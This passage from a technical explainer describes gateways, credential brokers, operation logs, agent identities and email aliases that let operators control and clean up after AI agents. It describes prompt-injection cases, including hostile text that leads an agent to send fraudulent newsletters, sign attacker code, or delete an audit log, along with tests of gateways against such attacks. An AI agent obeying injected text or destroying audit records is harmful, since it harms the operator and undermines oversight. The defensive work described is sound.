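A broker also gives the operator the kind of control that premise 3 requires. If the newsletter key exists only in the broker, deleting it there removes access for every script and copied placeholder in the sandbox. The owner doesn't have to find out where the agent put its copies.

The idea dates from the 1970s, when designers of shared computers studied capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object, such as a file, and carries permission to use it. A program can give copies to other programs, which is convenient but makes the permission harder to take back. *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures* adds that capabilities can outlast the process that created them, just as the shop's keys still exist after its agent is gone.

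Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, set out to let access be copied freely and still be revoked later. The thesis gives everyday examples of why trust may decline, such as an employee leaving a company or a renter paying late. It also considers subletting, in which access passes through several people before reaching the one who uses it. One of Redell's applications is the revocable parameter, for two programs that must work together without fully trusting each other.

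Later writers on capability security credit Redell with what they call the caretaker pattern. The owner of an object hands over a forwarder, which passes each request on to the object, rather than the object itself. People can copy their reference to the forwarder freely, but every copy stops working when the owner switches the forwarder off. A broker's entry is a forwarder, and the placeholder is a reference to it.

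In a capability system, the computer prevents anyone without a capability from reaching the object, but the newsletter service accepts the real key from anyone, whether or not the request comes through the shop's broker. Deleting the broker's entry therefore closes the forwarder but leaves the key valid. OpenAI states that deleting a stored credential does not revoke the original token with the service that issued it. If a copy of the key leaked earlier, the owner also has to cancel the key at the newsletter service. The order of these steps matters when an operator is revoking many things.

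How quickly a deletion takes effect depends on the product:

- In Docker's sandboxes, removing a service's secret takes effect without a restart. But if the owner removes a secret that applied to one sandbox, and a general secret exists for the same service, the general one takes over and the agent still has access.
- Infisical's proxy checks each active agent's permissions every 60 seconds by default, and stops attaching secrets once it finds that the operator has withdrawn them.
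- Anthropic's broker looks up credentials again periodically during a session, so a deletion reaches running agents. For a changed key, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* promises that running sessions will use the new value on their next call.
- In OpenAI's hosted sandboxes, a replaced secret applies only to new sessions, and deleting a credential does not stop a running one. The operator has to cancel the session as well.

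Before relying on deleting a secret to cut off an agent's access, an operator should test that it works, ideally with a harmless request that succeeds before the deletion and fails afterwards. Docker can fetch a secret from a password manager when the proxy needs it, and for known services it caches the result for 55 minutes by default. Changing the entry in the password manager may therefore not affect the sandbox for most of an hour.

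Anthropic lets an operator archive or delete a credential. Both destroy the secret, but only archiving keeps a record that the credential existed. Archiving is therefore the better choice for an operator who later needs to list what an agent could reach.

### The confused deputy

A broker keeps the key from a misled agent but will still use it on the agent's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic account of this problem. A compiler had permission to write to a system directory that held its usage statistics and the computer's billing file. A user asked the compiler to save debugging output and gave the billing file's name as the destination. The user had no right to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed it and the output overwrote the billing records. The compiler was a deputy with two sources of authority, and it used its own authority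 for a request that should have depended on the user's.

An SSH agent (not an AI agent) is a program that holds a person's private keys and signs whatever other programs send it. Docker can connect one to a sandbox, so that programs inside can request signatures but can't read or copy the keys. A signature can log the sandbox in to a server or certify that the owner approved a code change. A misled AI agent can therefore put the owner's signature on an attacker's code without ever holding the key.

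The same thing can happen at the newsletter service. If hostile text persuades the agent to send subscribers a fraudulent offer, the request goes to the right host with the placeholder in the right header, so the broker attaches the key. Kodathala acknowledges that checking the user's identity doesn't help here. An injected instruction that runs under the user's own authority is subject only to the user's limits.

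Hardy's solution was to make the user supply a capability for the output file, so that the compiler would write with the user's authority. Infisical's *Agent Vault* describes a similar approach for an agent shared by several people, in which the agent can work with the credentials and permissions of whoever invoked it. This stops a junior employee from using a manager's access through the agent. It gives the shop little protection, because the owner is the only user and the hostile instruction comes from a web page.

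Operators usually restrict how each secret can be used, to limit what the broker can do on an agent's behalf. They can restrict a secret to specific hosts, operations and agents.

Brokers most often bind a secret to specific hosts. OpenAI uses one list for the hosts a sandbox may connect to and another for the hosts that may receive a particular secret. The shop's agent could then read a help site, and the broker would not send the newsletter key there. Anthropic's system lets operators leave a secret unrestricted, but Anthropic notes that the sandbox's network policy is then the only limit on where the secret can go.

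Binding a credential to particular operations limits what a misled agent can do at a permitted host. Infisical's *Agent Vault* can restrict access to particular request methods, web paths and tools. The owner could let the agent upload a draft issue but not send it, and then send it themselves.

Binding each credential to one agent prevents that agent's mistakes from exposing another's accounts. Infisical allows agents with different jobs to share an identity but describes the drawbacks: the shared identity needs every permission that any of the agents needs, an attacker who controls one agent gets all of those permissions, revoking the identity stops every agent, and the logs don't show which agent acted.

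Kodathala's test on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, gives some evidence that limits on operations help. In each condition, two models each faced 20 pairings of a banking task with an attack. The gateway allowed payments only to known payees, and its policy blocked all seven calls the models made on the attacker's behalf, including two password changes. Kodathala credits the limits on what a call could contain rather than the identity checks, because the attack and the real user shared one identity.

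The limits also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the models' success on ordinary tasks fell from 100 to 80 percent. Neither model completed any attack with or without the gateway, so the test confirms that the rule works but not that it prevented a loss.

Bindings don't prevent a permitted agent from using a permitted operation for a bad purpose. If an owner authorises the agent to send the newsletter, that authorisation also covers a bad newsletter. The broker will record the action accurately, but that record may be the only help the owner gets.

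### Secrets that escape the broker

Some services repeat parts of a request in their replies, for example in an error message, and these may include the key. A broker can filter out many of these copies. Docker masks exact copies of its custom secrets and several common encodings of them, but gives no guarantee. Varlock likewise treats this filtering as an extra precaution and advises operators to bind a secret only to hosts they trust not to return it. If the filter misses a copy, the agent has a real key, and the best the broker can do is record the reply, which helps only if somebody searches the record for the secret.

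A broker also has no control over the supply of secrets that it never issued. The agent may find a token in an old configuration file or on a public web page, and agents did use publicly exposed credentials in 2026. The broker can't capture such a secret in the useful sense, because the owner can't end access by deleting an entry that doesn't exist. But it may be able to block its use:

- Overwriting the login header, as Docker does for known services, should replace a found token with the owner's own credential.
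- NVIDIA's router removes any credentials that the sandbox supplies with a model call before it adds the real ones.
- Infisical's proxy can reject every request to a host that has no entry. This is not the default, because agents also need to read documentation and install software, so such requests normally go through untouched.

If none of these applies, the log shows only that the agent contacted the host, or at best that it sent an unfamiliar credential. When that credential belongs to a stranger, the owner can report it but has no right to cancel it.

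Derived credentials are the most serious limit for an operator who wants to clean up after an agent. A derived credential is a new key or token obtained by using an earlier one. The shop's list of leftovers includes any API keys the agent created while using the owner's login through the broker. The broker attaches the login to the outgoing request, and the new key comes back in the reply. Anthropic says its substitution works only on outgoing requests, so a token in a reply reaches the sandbox in readable form. Deleting the original login from the broker does not revoke the new key.

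A broker can capture a derived credential if it recognises the reply that contains it. For the OAuth logins it manages, Docker's proxy keeps the real tokens and gives the sandbox a stand-in, unless the sandbox's configuration turns this off. For other exchanges, Anthropic tells operators to obtain the token themselves and store it in the broker. Some issuers reduce the problem by linking tokens to their origin, though ordinary API keys often have no such link. At WorkOS, which provides login systems for other companies' software, revoking an agent's session cancels every access token issued under it, along with the refresh token used to obtain new ones.

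If the broker can't capture the new key, it can block the request that would create it, provided the operator has limited the secret to operations other than creating keys. Otherwise the broker can only record the exchange, and a full record of the reply would contain a working key.

Blocking all key creation isn't always practical. The shop's Friday job, for example, needs a real key because its script runs at the code host, outside the gateway, where a placeholder would fail. The owner must either add a key to the code host's settings by hand or use software outside the sandbox that can create the key, deliver it to the code host and record its identifier, all without showing the key to the agent. That software has to support the specific operations of both services.

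## Allow-listed integrations that record operations, not just connections

An allow-listed integration, one of the gateway's five components, can create the newsletter key and record its identifier. The first half of premise 2, that the record names the outside object, depends on this integration.

A list of permitted hosts controls where the agent can connect, while a list of permitted operations controls what it can do there. The owner might let the agent create API keys, add webhooks and upload drafts at the newsletter service, and nothing else. An attempt to change the billing plan would then fail, even though the request goes to the same host. The creation of one key might appear in the two kinds of log like this:

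| | Connection log | Operation log |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that allowed it | Newsletter service, port 443 | Create API key, at most two per task |
| Time | 14:02 to 14:09 | 14:02:16 |
| Source | Sandbox 3 | Agent "shop-1", task "launch newsletter" |
| Action | Encrypted connection, 38 kB sent, 112 kB received | Create API key named "issue upload" |
| Outside object | Unknown | API key, identifier key_58 |
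| Way to end it | Unknown | Delete API key key_58 |

Many services show a key's secret only once and afterwards refer to the key by a short identifier, which is enough to find and delete the key but not to log in. The integration can log the identifier, pass the secret to the credential broker and give the agent a placeholder. A broker without knowledge of the service would probably have let this derived credential through to the agent.

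### From a tool call to a stored identifier

Many integrations share a common interface, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) describes it as an open protocol that connects language-model applications with outside data sources and tools. A program called an MCP server offers the tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema, which defines the arguments that the tool accepts and the type of each one. An MCP gateway sits between the agent and the servers. With a gateway that keeps full records, creating the key would take these steps:

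1. The agent's software asks for the available tools, and the gateway returns only the permitted ones.
2. The model calls the tool for creating keys, with "issue upload" as the key's name and "upload drafts" as its permission.
3. The gateway checks the arguments against the schema and rejects the call if one is missing or has the wrong type.
4. The gateway checks its policy to decide whether this agent may create this kind of key for this task.
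5. The gateway opens a log entry, attaches the owner's credential and sends the request to the newsletter service.
6. The service replies with the new key and its identifier. The gateway adds the identifier to the log entry and keeps the secret from the agent.

The check in step 4 is still necessary when step 1 hides forbidden tools. Help Net Security's *AI Agent Gateway* describes an open-source MCP gateway, made by Tuskira, that does both. If hostile text causes an agent to call a tool that was never on its list, the gateway still blocks the call and logs the attempt. Each agent presents a key and the name of a profile, which determines the tools it may use. Unless the operator ties the key to one profile during set-up, anyone who holds the key can request any profile, which undermines the list.

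Step 6 is easy to leave out. InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* presents a sample gateway with a single tool, which applies a plan describing the servers and networks a company wants. The gateway checks the arguments, and a policy engine then checks which agent is asking, which environment the plan would change, whether the plan matches a registered one and whether it is working hours. If both checks pass, the gateway queues a job and returns the job's identifier. To find a server the job created, the operator would still have to search the job's output, because the identifier refers only to the gateway's own job. InfoQ presents the code as a reference implementation, not a hardened product.

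The sample policy also rejects plans labelled as destroying infrastructure. This is a sensible limit on an agent, but an operator must be able to destroy a server that the agent should not have created. The operator therefore needs some permissions that the agent must not have.

MCP's standard tool descriptions don't fill these gaps. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains on its blog that a server can attach four hints to a tool: whether it only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe and whether it reaches outside systems. None of these hints identifies the object a call will create or the call that would remove it. Creating an API key only adds something, so a server following the blog's advice would mark it as non-destructive. Software that warns users only about destructive calls would then not warn them about a key that may outlast the agent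 by years.

The hints can also be false, since a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. MCP therefore requires client software to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Identifiers can be false too if the gateway forwards the call to somebody else's MCP server, which then contacts the newsletter service, because the log contains whatever that server reports. The record is more reliable if the gateway calls the newsletter service itself, or if it asks the service for a list of keys afterwards and finds key_58 there.

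### One record format for many services

The shop's agent uses three services that have different names for similar operations. Mishra and Sharad give their gateway four functions that turn calls to such services into one kind of record. The gateway intercepts each call and extracts the operation, the outcome and any stable identifier of the resource. It then attaches the delegation and the agent, translates the service's name for the operation into a common vocabulary using fixed rules, and emits the event. The basic vocabulary has four verbs (read, write, share and invoke), and operators can add others, such as delete and revoke. The owner could then use a single query to find everything one agent wrote across the three services.

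The translation loses some detail that matters for cleanup. Creating a key and renaming one are both writes, but the owner would undo the first by deleting the key and the second by restoring the old name. The record can also include the service's own name for the operation, though Mishra and Sharad make that field optional.

The format also makes the identifier and address of the outside resource optional. The seven required fields are the time, the event's own identifier, the delegation, the person, the agent, the tool and the verb. From a record that meets only this minimum, the owner can therefore learn that an agent wrote something at the newsletter service, but not what it wrote. The format can hold the information required by premise 2, and a sample record for a newly created document does include the document's identifier. But an operator who adopts the format for listing leftovers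 should make the resource identifier compulsory for every operation that changes something.

Mishra and Sharad tested the records on simulated activity by 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, and on about 70,000 events from real tool calls in a small deployment. In the simulation, they compared the gateway's delegation identifiers with methods of grouping events in ordinary logs. When a task ran separate steps in several tools, grouping events by execution trace recovered a median of 6 percent of a delegation's events. The most elaborate method typically recovered all of them, but left more than 1,000 ways to divide the events among delegations. The gateway's identifiers recovered every event that passed through the gateway, though Mishra and Sharad note that this follows from the design.

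These results concern the second half of premise 2, which ties effects to a task. The experiments did not measure how often a record identifies the outside object, which probably depends more on the services than on the format.

### Checking an operation before it runs

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system in which agents have no general network access. Before an agent starts, it must submit a manifest declaring the data it will read, the places it will write to and the operations it needs. The system then builds an environment that contains only those operations. To affect anything outside, the agent submits a structured intent, which is a request with fixed fields, such as one to upload a file or send a message. A component called the Logic Shutter checks whether the manifest covers the request. If it does, the Semantic Boundary Gateway carries out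 the request using credentials that the agent never receives.

Each network permission in this design specifies a domain, a URL path prefix, a request method, a type of data and a usage limit. The shop's permission could allow the agent to send two key-creation requests, using POST, to the newsletter service's path for keys. This is much narrower than a list of allowed hosts, and the usage limit would stop an agent stuck in a loop from creating fifty keys.

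The log entry for an intent includes the caller, the permission it used, the policy version, the decision, and digests of the input and output. A digest is a hash, so the operator can use it later to check that a given reply is the one that arrived, but nobody can recover the key's identifier from it. The operator would have to store the identifier separately.

Zhao and colleagues also warn that permitted operations can do harm when combined. An agent could fetch internal data, summarise it, write the summary to an approved document and upload the document, all within its permissions. They propose labels that follow data from its source to its destination, and human approval for risky routes. They present a conceptual design and report no experiments. They acknowledge that a manifest may misdescribe what an agent's code will do, and that no analysis can determine whether a manifest is accurate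 for arbitrary code.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a working system with a more modest aim. A library inside the agent's software catches each tool call and pauses it while a gateway decides what to do. The gateway extracts all the text in the arguments, including nested text, and compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks. It then applies the operator's policies and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. The gateway gives more weight to the content of the arguments than to the tool's name, so giving a dangerous tool a harmless name doesn't get a call through.

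Aegis chains its log entries by hash, as Kodathala's gateway does, and also signs each one with a key specific to the agent. Someone would therefore need both the signing key and control of the database to alter an entry.

In the main test, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks, which the researchers had assembled from published techniques. It found harmful text nested 20 levels deep and treated text nested 50 levels deep as suspicious because it exceeded the depth limit. Aegis's patterns cover the same categories as the attacks, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar ones. Yuan and colleagues accept that Aegis may miss those, and they exclude calls made outside the library. Aegis is therefore a form of cooperative admission unless the network blocks other routes.

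The test did not examine whether the log could list the lasting effects of permitted calls. A log entry signed before a call runs can't contain an identifier that the newsletter service issues afterwards, so the log needs a second entry recording the service's reply.

### Writes that wait until the agent has finished

In GitHub's agentic workflows, an AI agent works on a project as part of an automated job. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes the agent will try to write things it shouldn't and abuse legitimate channels. The agent therefore gets read-only access, and all its writes go through a separate system.

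GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) describes that system in detail. To open an issue (a discussion of a bug or task), the agent calls an MCP tool with a title and a body. The gateway checks the arguments, records the request in a file and reports success, although nothing has yet changed on GitHub. Once the agent has finished, a separate job with write permission reads the file. It enforces a limit on each type of operation, removes unsafe content from the text, checks that the agent may write to the project, and only then opens the issue. To mention that issue in another one, the agent uses a temporary identifier, which the job replaces with the real issue number.

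According to GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated maintenance, the system blocks any change that the operator has not declared. The one exception in the specification is that GitHub's software adds permission to open a single issue if a workflow declares no outputs.

The system also leaves a second list on GitHub. GitHub's user documentation, *Safe Outputs*, explains that every issue, comment, discussion and pull request (a proposed code change) from a workflow contains a hidden marker with the workflow's name. An operator can search a whole organisation for these markers, even if the gateway's log is lost. The marker identifies the workflow but not the run. To identify the run, the operator needs a visible footer, which workflow authors can turn off. The marker is part of an item's text, so it can't show that an agent added a label or assigned a task.

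This arrangement comes closer to satisfying premise 2 than the other designs for the operations it covers, because the job that makes the change can record the real issue number. It suits an agent that reads for a while and then reports. The shop's agent could not work this way throughout, because it needs an account at the newsletter service before it can create a key there.

### The identifier-and-inverse test

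An operator choosing which operations to permit can check that each one returns an identifier for the outside object and has a known inverse, meaning an operation that ends the effect when given that identifier. The inverse has to work after a reset and without the agent's help. It only has to revoke the effect, not reverse it, so deleting a key counts as the inverse of creating one.

| Operation | Identifier | Inverse | Result |
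|---|---|---|---|
| Create an API key | Key | Delete the key | Pass |
| Add a webhook | Webhook | Delete the webhook | Pass |
| Change the sender's name | Account and setting | Restore the old name | Pass, if the log holds the old name |
| Post a question | Post | Delete the post | Pass, though copies may remain |
| Schedule the Friday job | Job | Delete the job | Pass for the job but not for its runs |
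| Send an email | Message | None | Fail |

The permitted GitHub operations vary in how fully they can be undone. Removing a label undoes adding one, but closing an issue ends the discussion and leaves the text readable, and hiding a comment only collapses it. The list has no operation that undoes uploading a file or starting a session with another AI agent, so an operator would have to look for one elsewhere on GitHub.

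An operator can still permit an operation that fails the test, since some of these operations, such as sending a newsletter, are useful. But the operator then knows in advance that the list will include effects nobody can end, which is a good reason to set a low limit or require approval for each use, as Zhao and colleagues suggest for email.

### Browsers and general query tools

A browser tool fails the test almost completely. Its operations are clicking, typing, scrolling and the like, so the log might show that the agent clicked a button labelled "Continue" at 14:02. The click returns no identifier, and if it opened an account, the browser's back button won't close it. In Mishra and Sharad's vocabulary, a click that opens an account and a click that opens a menu might both become "invoke". Screenshots would help a person work out what happened, but a list should make that investigation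 unnecessary.

The owner can use integrations where they exist and limit the browser to reading everywhere else. But an agent may need the browser to register with a service that has no integration. The best evidence of the new account may then be the confirmation email, if it reaches a mailbox the operator controls.

A tool that runs any database query is harder to judge, because its log looks complete but may lack what is needed to undo a query. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback, and hostile text in the feedback leads the agent to submit a query that reads the table of users and deletes the audit log. The call has the right tool name and one argument of the right type, and the gateway can record it in full. But the record doesn't show which rows existed before the deletion, and each query needs a different operation to undo it.

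Santos-Grueiro (2026) points out in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* that a schema checks only names and types. Some arguments that look like data, such as database queries, shell commands and configuration files, are instructions to the system that receives them. The paper's gateway therefore requires authorisation for the exact effect such an argument would have on the system's current state. In 400 trials with coding tasks, the agent completed 231 safely and no unauthorised effect got through. The guarantee depends on someone writing a correct validator for each kind of instruction.

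Zhao and colleagues' design forbids running arbitrary commands and splits general tools into specific operations. The shop's query tool could become "add subscriber", "remove subscriber" and "count subscribers". Adding a subscriber returns an identifier, removing one takes an identifier, and each operation undoes the other. Counting changes nothing. This works well for routine jobs, but an agent exploring an unfamiliar database will need queries that nobody anticipated. The owner could provide a read-only database login for those.

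### Permitted services that act on their own

The Friday job passes the identifier-and-inverse test, but its runs and mailings are second-order effects. An outside service produces such effects when it acts on something the agent set up there, and they do not go through the gateway.

Some operations exist to start other processes. GitHub's list includes starting other automated workflows, by default up to three per run, and opening a session with another AI agent. Its specification treats chains of workflows that trigger one another as a threat because they can use up resources. The limit of three applies to workflows the agent starts directly and may not apply to any that those workflows start. Mishra and Sharad's records have a field that links a delegation to its parent, so an agent started by another agent remains traceable. This works only if the new agent's calls also go through a gateway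 that fills in the field, which is unlikely for a session on somebody else's machines.

Ordinary text can have the same result. Santos-Grueiro notes that a comment may set off a webhook, a bot or a later agent that reads it. The log would show that the agent posted a harmless-looking comment, but the consequences would appear only in the records of whatever responded to it. An integration designer therefore has to know how the receiving service is configured, and that configuration can change after the operator approves the operation.

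For operations that leave a standing instruction behind, the test should also require the service to provide a history of what the instruction has caused, which the operator can retrieve with the identifier in the log. The owner could then use the Friday job's identifier to get a list of every run from the code host, and the script could record the identifier of each mailing. If a service keeps no such history, the operator can at least require an end date when the agent creates the instruction.

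GitHub's software can set an end date for issues and close them when they expire. It does this by adding a maintenance workflow to the project, which runs as often as every two hours. That workflow is itself a scheduled job, so it belongs on the operator's list.

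## Per-agent identities and email aliases

The second half of premise 2, that the record names the agent, requires each agent to have its own identity, made up of a name and a credential. When agent "shop-1" creates key_58, the gateway uses the credential to verify that the request came from shop-1, and the log records that name. The recorded name is only as reliable as the credential.

Operators often take one of two shortcuts instead. One is a shared service account, a login that a company creates for software and that several programs use. The other is a borrowed human login, where the agent uses a person's own account as if it were that person. With a borrowed login, the newsletter service's history would show that the owner made the agent's keys, and the owner would have to remember which keys they had made themselves.

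According to *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), people commonly give agents their personal or work logins. NIST objects that this leaves gaps in accountability, which matter most for financial transactions and health information, where an organisation may have to prove who did something.

A log entry can name the right agent and still mislead the reader. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives a hypothetical example. An attacker takes over a minor tool used by a company's AI purchasing agent, then uses it to change contracts and approve payments. Because a trusted agent carried out every action, the audit log looks legitimate and the attack takes longer to detect.

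### Naming the person as well as the agent

A gateway can hide who made a request. If it uses one service account to contact the newsletter service, requests from shop-1, other agents and the owner all appear under that account. The service's history is then little help in checking whether the gateway's log names the right agent or person, and the service can't apply different limits to different employees.

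A delegation token solves this problem at services that accept one. The OAuth standard for token exchange distinguishes delegation from impersonation. An impersonation token names only the user, so the agent looks exactly like that user. A delegation token names both. To get one, the gateway sends the token issuer proof of the owner's authority and the agent's own credential. The issuer checks that this agent may act for this owner, and returns a short-lived token with fields like these:

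| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| sub (subject) | Shop owner | Names the person whose authority the agent is using |
| act (actor) | shop-1 | Names the agent making the request |
| aud (audience) | Newsletter service | Names the service that should accept the token |
| scope | Create API keys | Limits what the agent can do with the token |
| exp (expiry) | 14:17 | Sets the time when the token stops working |

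If shop-1 passes part of the job to a second agent, the next token can name the second agent in its actor field and nest shop-1 inside that field as the previous actor. Under the standard, services should base access decisions only on the user and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information. The chain therefore helps someone reading the log but doesn't reduce anyone's rights. NIST mentions a newer specification, Transaction Tokens, which is meant to reduce authority each time one agent delegates to another.

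Many services accept only an ordinary API key, which has no field for an actor. If the service allows several keys, the owner can create one for each agent, so that the service's history distinguishes the agents. If the agents share a key, only the gateway's log shows that the request came from shop-1. A separate key or a delegation token may not identify the task, so the operator still needs something like the delegation identifier that Mishra and Sharad's gateway attaches to each action.

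### What NIST and the six agencies ask for

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft that sets out NIST's plans for a project on agent identity, mostly as questions. Booth and colleagues ask what information an agent's identity must include, and whether that information should be fixed or change with the task. They also ask how to issue and revoke an agent's keys, how to handle an agent acting on a person's behalf, and how to make logs that nobody can alter and that trace each action to a human authorisation.

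The paper lists existing standards that the project might use. Besides OAuth, they include SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities, and SCIM, which automates the creation and removal of accounts across many systems. SCIM is the most relevant to cleaning up what an agent leaves behind, because an operator could use it to remove one agent's accounts at several services at once. It works only with services that support it and the operator has connected in advance, so it wouldn't remove an account that the agent opened through a public sign-up page.

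The project's initial scope largely excludes public sign-up pages. Booth and colleagues focus on agents inside enterprises, where the operator has more control over both the agent and the systems it uses. They leave out external agents from untrusted sources, but say later work could cover individual or public-facing agents. The shop's agent is external to the form service, which has no particular reason to trust it. NIST accepts that this case is harder, since a consumer service may be unable to tell an agent from a person, especially if the person has shared their login.

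Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an announcement for a conference talk, reports over 600 formal responses to the paper. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of those comments and a request for more. (The NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI" stands for super intelligence.) The planned practice guide, with worked examples, has not yet been published. NIST also ran a separate request for information on securing agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026) summarises the responses and lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare, Ericsson and the OpenID Foundation as supporters of unique agent credentials, limited authority and very fast revocation. Their support is unsurprising, since some of these companies sell identity products.

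The six-agency guide makes recommendations that an operator can already follow. Developers should build each agent as a distinct principal (an entity that other systems can recognise and give rights to) with its own keys or certificates. The operator should keep a registry of agents, compare it periodically with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't listed. Credentials should expire when the job ends. Agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges. They should be able to delegate without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

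Comparing the registry with the running agents can reveal agents that nobody registered and registered identities whose agents no longer exist. Those identities are themselves leftovers, because somebody may still be able to use their keys. The registry doesn't list the accounts that agents have opened elsewhere, so the shop could keep a perfect registry and still not know about its account at the form service.

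### Accounts of their own

One proposal is to treat an agent like a short-term contractor. A company gives a contractor a login in their own name instead of lending them the owner's password. It limits that login to the job and disables it when the contract ends, and the history shows the contractor's name beside their work. Companies could do the same for an agent using tools they already own, and the agent's colleagues would find the records easy to read.

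Microsoft's Entra Agent ID implements something close to this. It places agents in the same directory that a company uses for its staff. Each agent's identity comes from a blueprint, a template for one kind of agent, and has a sponsor, a person responsible for it. An administrator can block a single agent or every agent made from one blueprint. An agent that needs a mailbox can have a linked user account. This works well for services that use the directory for login, but blocking shop-1 in the directory would not affect a form-service account for which the agent had created a separate password.

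A website that doesn't use the company's directory can still recognise an agent if the agent's requests carry a signature. Under a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth, software signs web requests with a private key and tells the website where to find the public key that verifies the signature. If the key belongs to the company that makes the agent, the signature identifies the product but not the customer. An operator who wants the website to distinguish between agents needs one key per agent, preferably held at the gateway so that the agent can't copy it. The website also has to store the key's identity with any account the agent opens, or it can't later tell the operator which accounts shop-1 created.

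Some platforms also open accounts with outside suppliers on an agent's behalf. If the agent asks for a database, for example, the platform sets up the account, arranges payment and returns the login details. The platform's list of suppliers is then a convenient record of these accounts. Before relying on it, the operator should check who owns each account and whether it stays open if the operator leaves the platform.

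The comparison with contractors is sound for access inside a company, but weaker outside it. A contractor usually has a phone, a bank account and a legal name, and can be held to a contract. An agent has none of these unless the operator supplies them. Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* reproduces an email from a sender that described itself as an autonomous agent with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. It said it had orders not to borrow its operator's identity, forge documents, defeat identity checks or pass itself off as human. These are sensible rules, but an agent that follows them needs somebody else to register for it at any service that requires proof of a person's identity.

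### Three kinds of alias

If a service asks only for an email address, the operator can give the agent an alias instead of access to a person's mailbox. The alias can show which agent used it and on which service. There are three common ways to create an alias.

A tagged address adds a label to an existing address, usually after a plus sign. RFC 5233, a technical standard for email filters, splits the part before the @ into a user, which identifies the mailbox, and a detail, which filters can use to sort messages. It doesn't require mail systems to support tags, but many do.

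An operator who owns a domain can instead accept mail for any address at it, and so give the agent a new address for every registration without setting up a mailbox for each. A third option is a masked address from a forwarding provider. It is typically a random string at the provider's domain, and messages sent to it are forwarded to the real address.

| | Tagged address | Address at the operator's domain | Masked forwarding address |
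|---|---|---|---|
| Example for the form service | owner+shop1-forms@shop.example | shop1-forms@shop.example | k7x2p9@masked.example |
| Does the address itself name the agent? | Yes, unless the site removes the tag | Yes | No, so the operator needs a list |
| Does it hide the operator? | No | Only if the domain doesn't name them | Usually |
| Can the agent invent a new one? | Yes | Yes, if the domain accepts every address | Only with access to the provider |
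| What else does it depend on? | The main mailbox | Renewing the domain | The forwarding provider staying in business |

If an agent makes up a tagged address or an address at the operator's domain, that address may not be on the gateway's list of aliases, but the service's messages still reach the operator. A careless agent that does this therefore leaves evidence in the operator's mail. Addresses at the shop's own domain are probably its best choice, since they name the agent and look ordinary to other websites.

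### The mailbox as a second register

Most services send an email when somebody opens an account, either to confirm the address or to welcome the customer. If the shop's agent used a different alias for each of its three accounts, the mailbox would contain dated messages from the newsletter service, the form service and the code host, each with an alias that names shop-1. The owner could build a list of accounts from these messages even if the gateway had recorded only encrypted connections.

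The mailbox also keeps receiving messages after a reset. A service may send notices about a renewal, a new login, an added API key or a failed job. For example, the code host might report that the Friday script has stopped working. The owner can learn about some second-order effects from these messages, but each service decides which events to report, and a scheduled job that works as intended may never generate a message.

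The mailbox is most useful when the owner compares it with the gateway's log:

- If both contain the account, the owner can be fairly confident that it exists.
- If only the log contains it, the registration may have failed, or the service may not send email.
- If only the mailbox contains it, the agent may have reached the service by a route that the gateway doesn't record. A stranger may also have typed in the address.

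This comparison is useful only if the agent can't delete messages. The safest arrangement is for the gateway to read the mailbox, find the confirmation message from the expected service and give the agent only the link or code it needs. That also keeps password-reset messages away from the agent and reduces its exposure to hostile text, which anyone who learns an alias can send. The six-agency guide warns that if an agent can read email freely, an attacker could send it a phishing message with instructions to download malware.

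### Taking over an account with a reset message

If the agent registered at the form service with shop1-forms@shop.example, the owner can get in even though the reset erased the only copy of the password:

1. The owner opens the form service's login page, selects the option for a forgotten password and enters the alias.
2. The service sends a reset link to the alias, and it arrives in the owner's mailbox.
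3. The owner sets a new password and logs in.
4. The owner checks the recovery address and phone number, and ends any other sessions, because a new password doesn't always log out existing ones.
5. The owner looks for API keys, webhooks, connected applications and other users, which may also keep working after the password changes.
6. The owner exports the subscriber list, removes the webhook and closes the account.

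This meets the requirement in premise 3, but only if the owner still controls the recovery address. A stranger who obtained the login could have replaced the alias with their own address. Many services notify the old address of such a change, which warns the owner and may give them a short time to reverse it.

Two-factor authentication can also prevent the owner from logging in after a password reset. If the agent set up an authenticator app in its working environment, the secret that generates the codes was deleted when the operator reset that environment. The gateway therefore has to save any authenticator secret and backup codes during registration, just as the credential broker saves passwords.

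Anyone who controls the mailbox effectively controls nearly every account registered through it, so an operator who uses aliases should protect that mailbox at least as carefully as the broker.

### Where aliases fail

Some websites reject addresses that contain a plus sign. Others remove the tag after it, so messages still reach the owner but no longer show which agent used the address. Other websites refuse addresses from well-known forwarding providers, because people use them to open many free accounts. An ordinary address at the operator's own domain avoids most of these refusals.

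A service may ask for a phone number instead of, or as well as, an email address. The operator then needs a number that can receive the agent's codes and will still be available for account recovery. Many services limit how many accounts can use one number, so agents may not be able to share one, and giving each agent its own could be expensive. If the agent signs in through an existing account, for example with the "Sign in with Google" option, there may be no new password to reset. The Google account's page of connected services may be the best list of these registrations.

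Some services don't involve email. A site may issue an API key immediately, or let visitors post without an account. The mailbox will contain no record of these actions, so the operator has to rely on the gateway's records.

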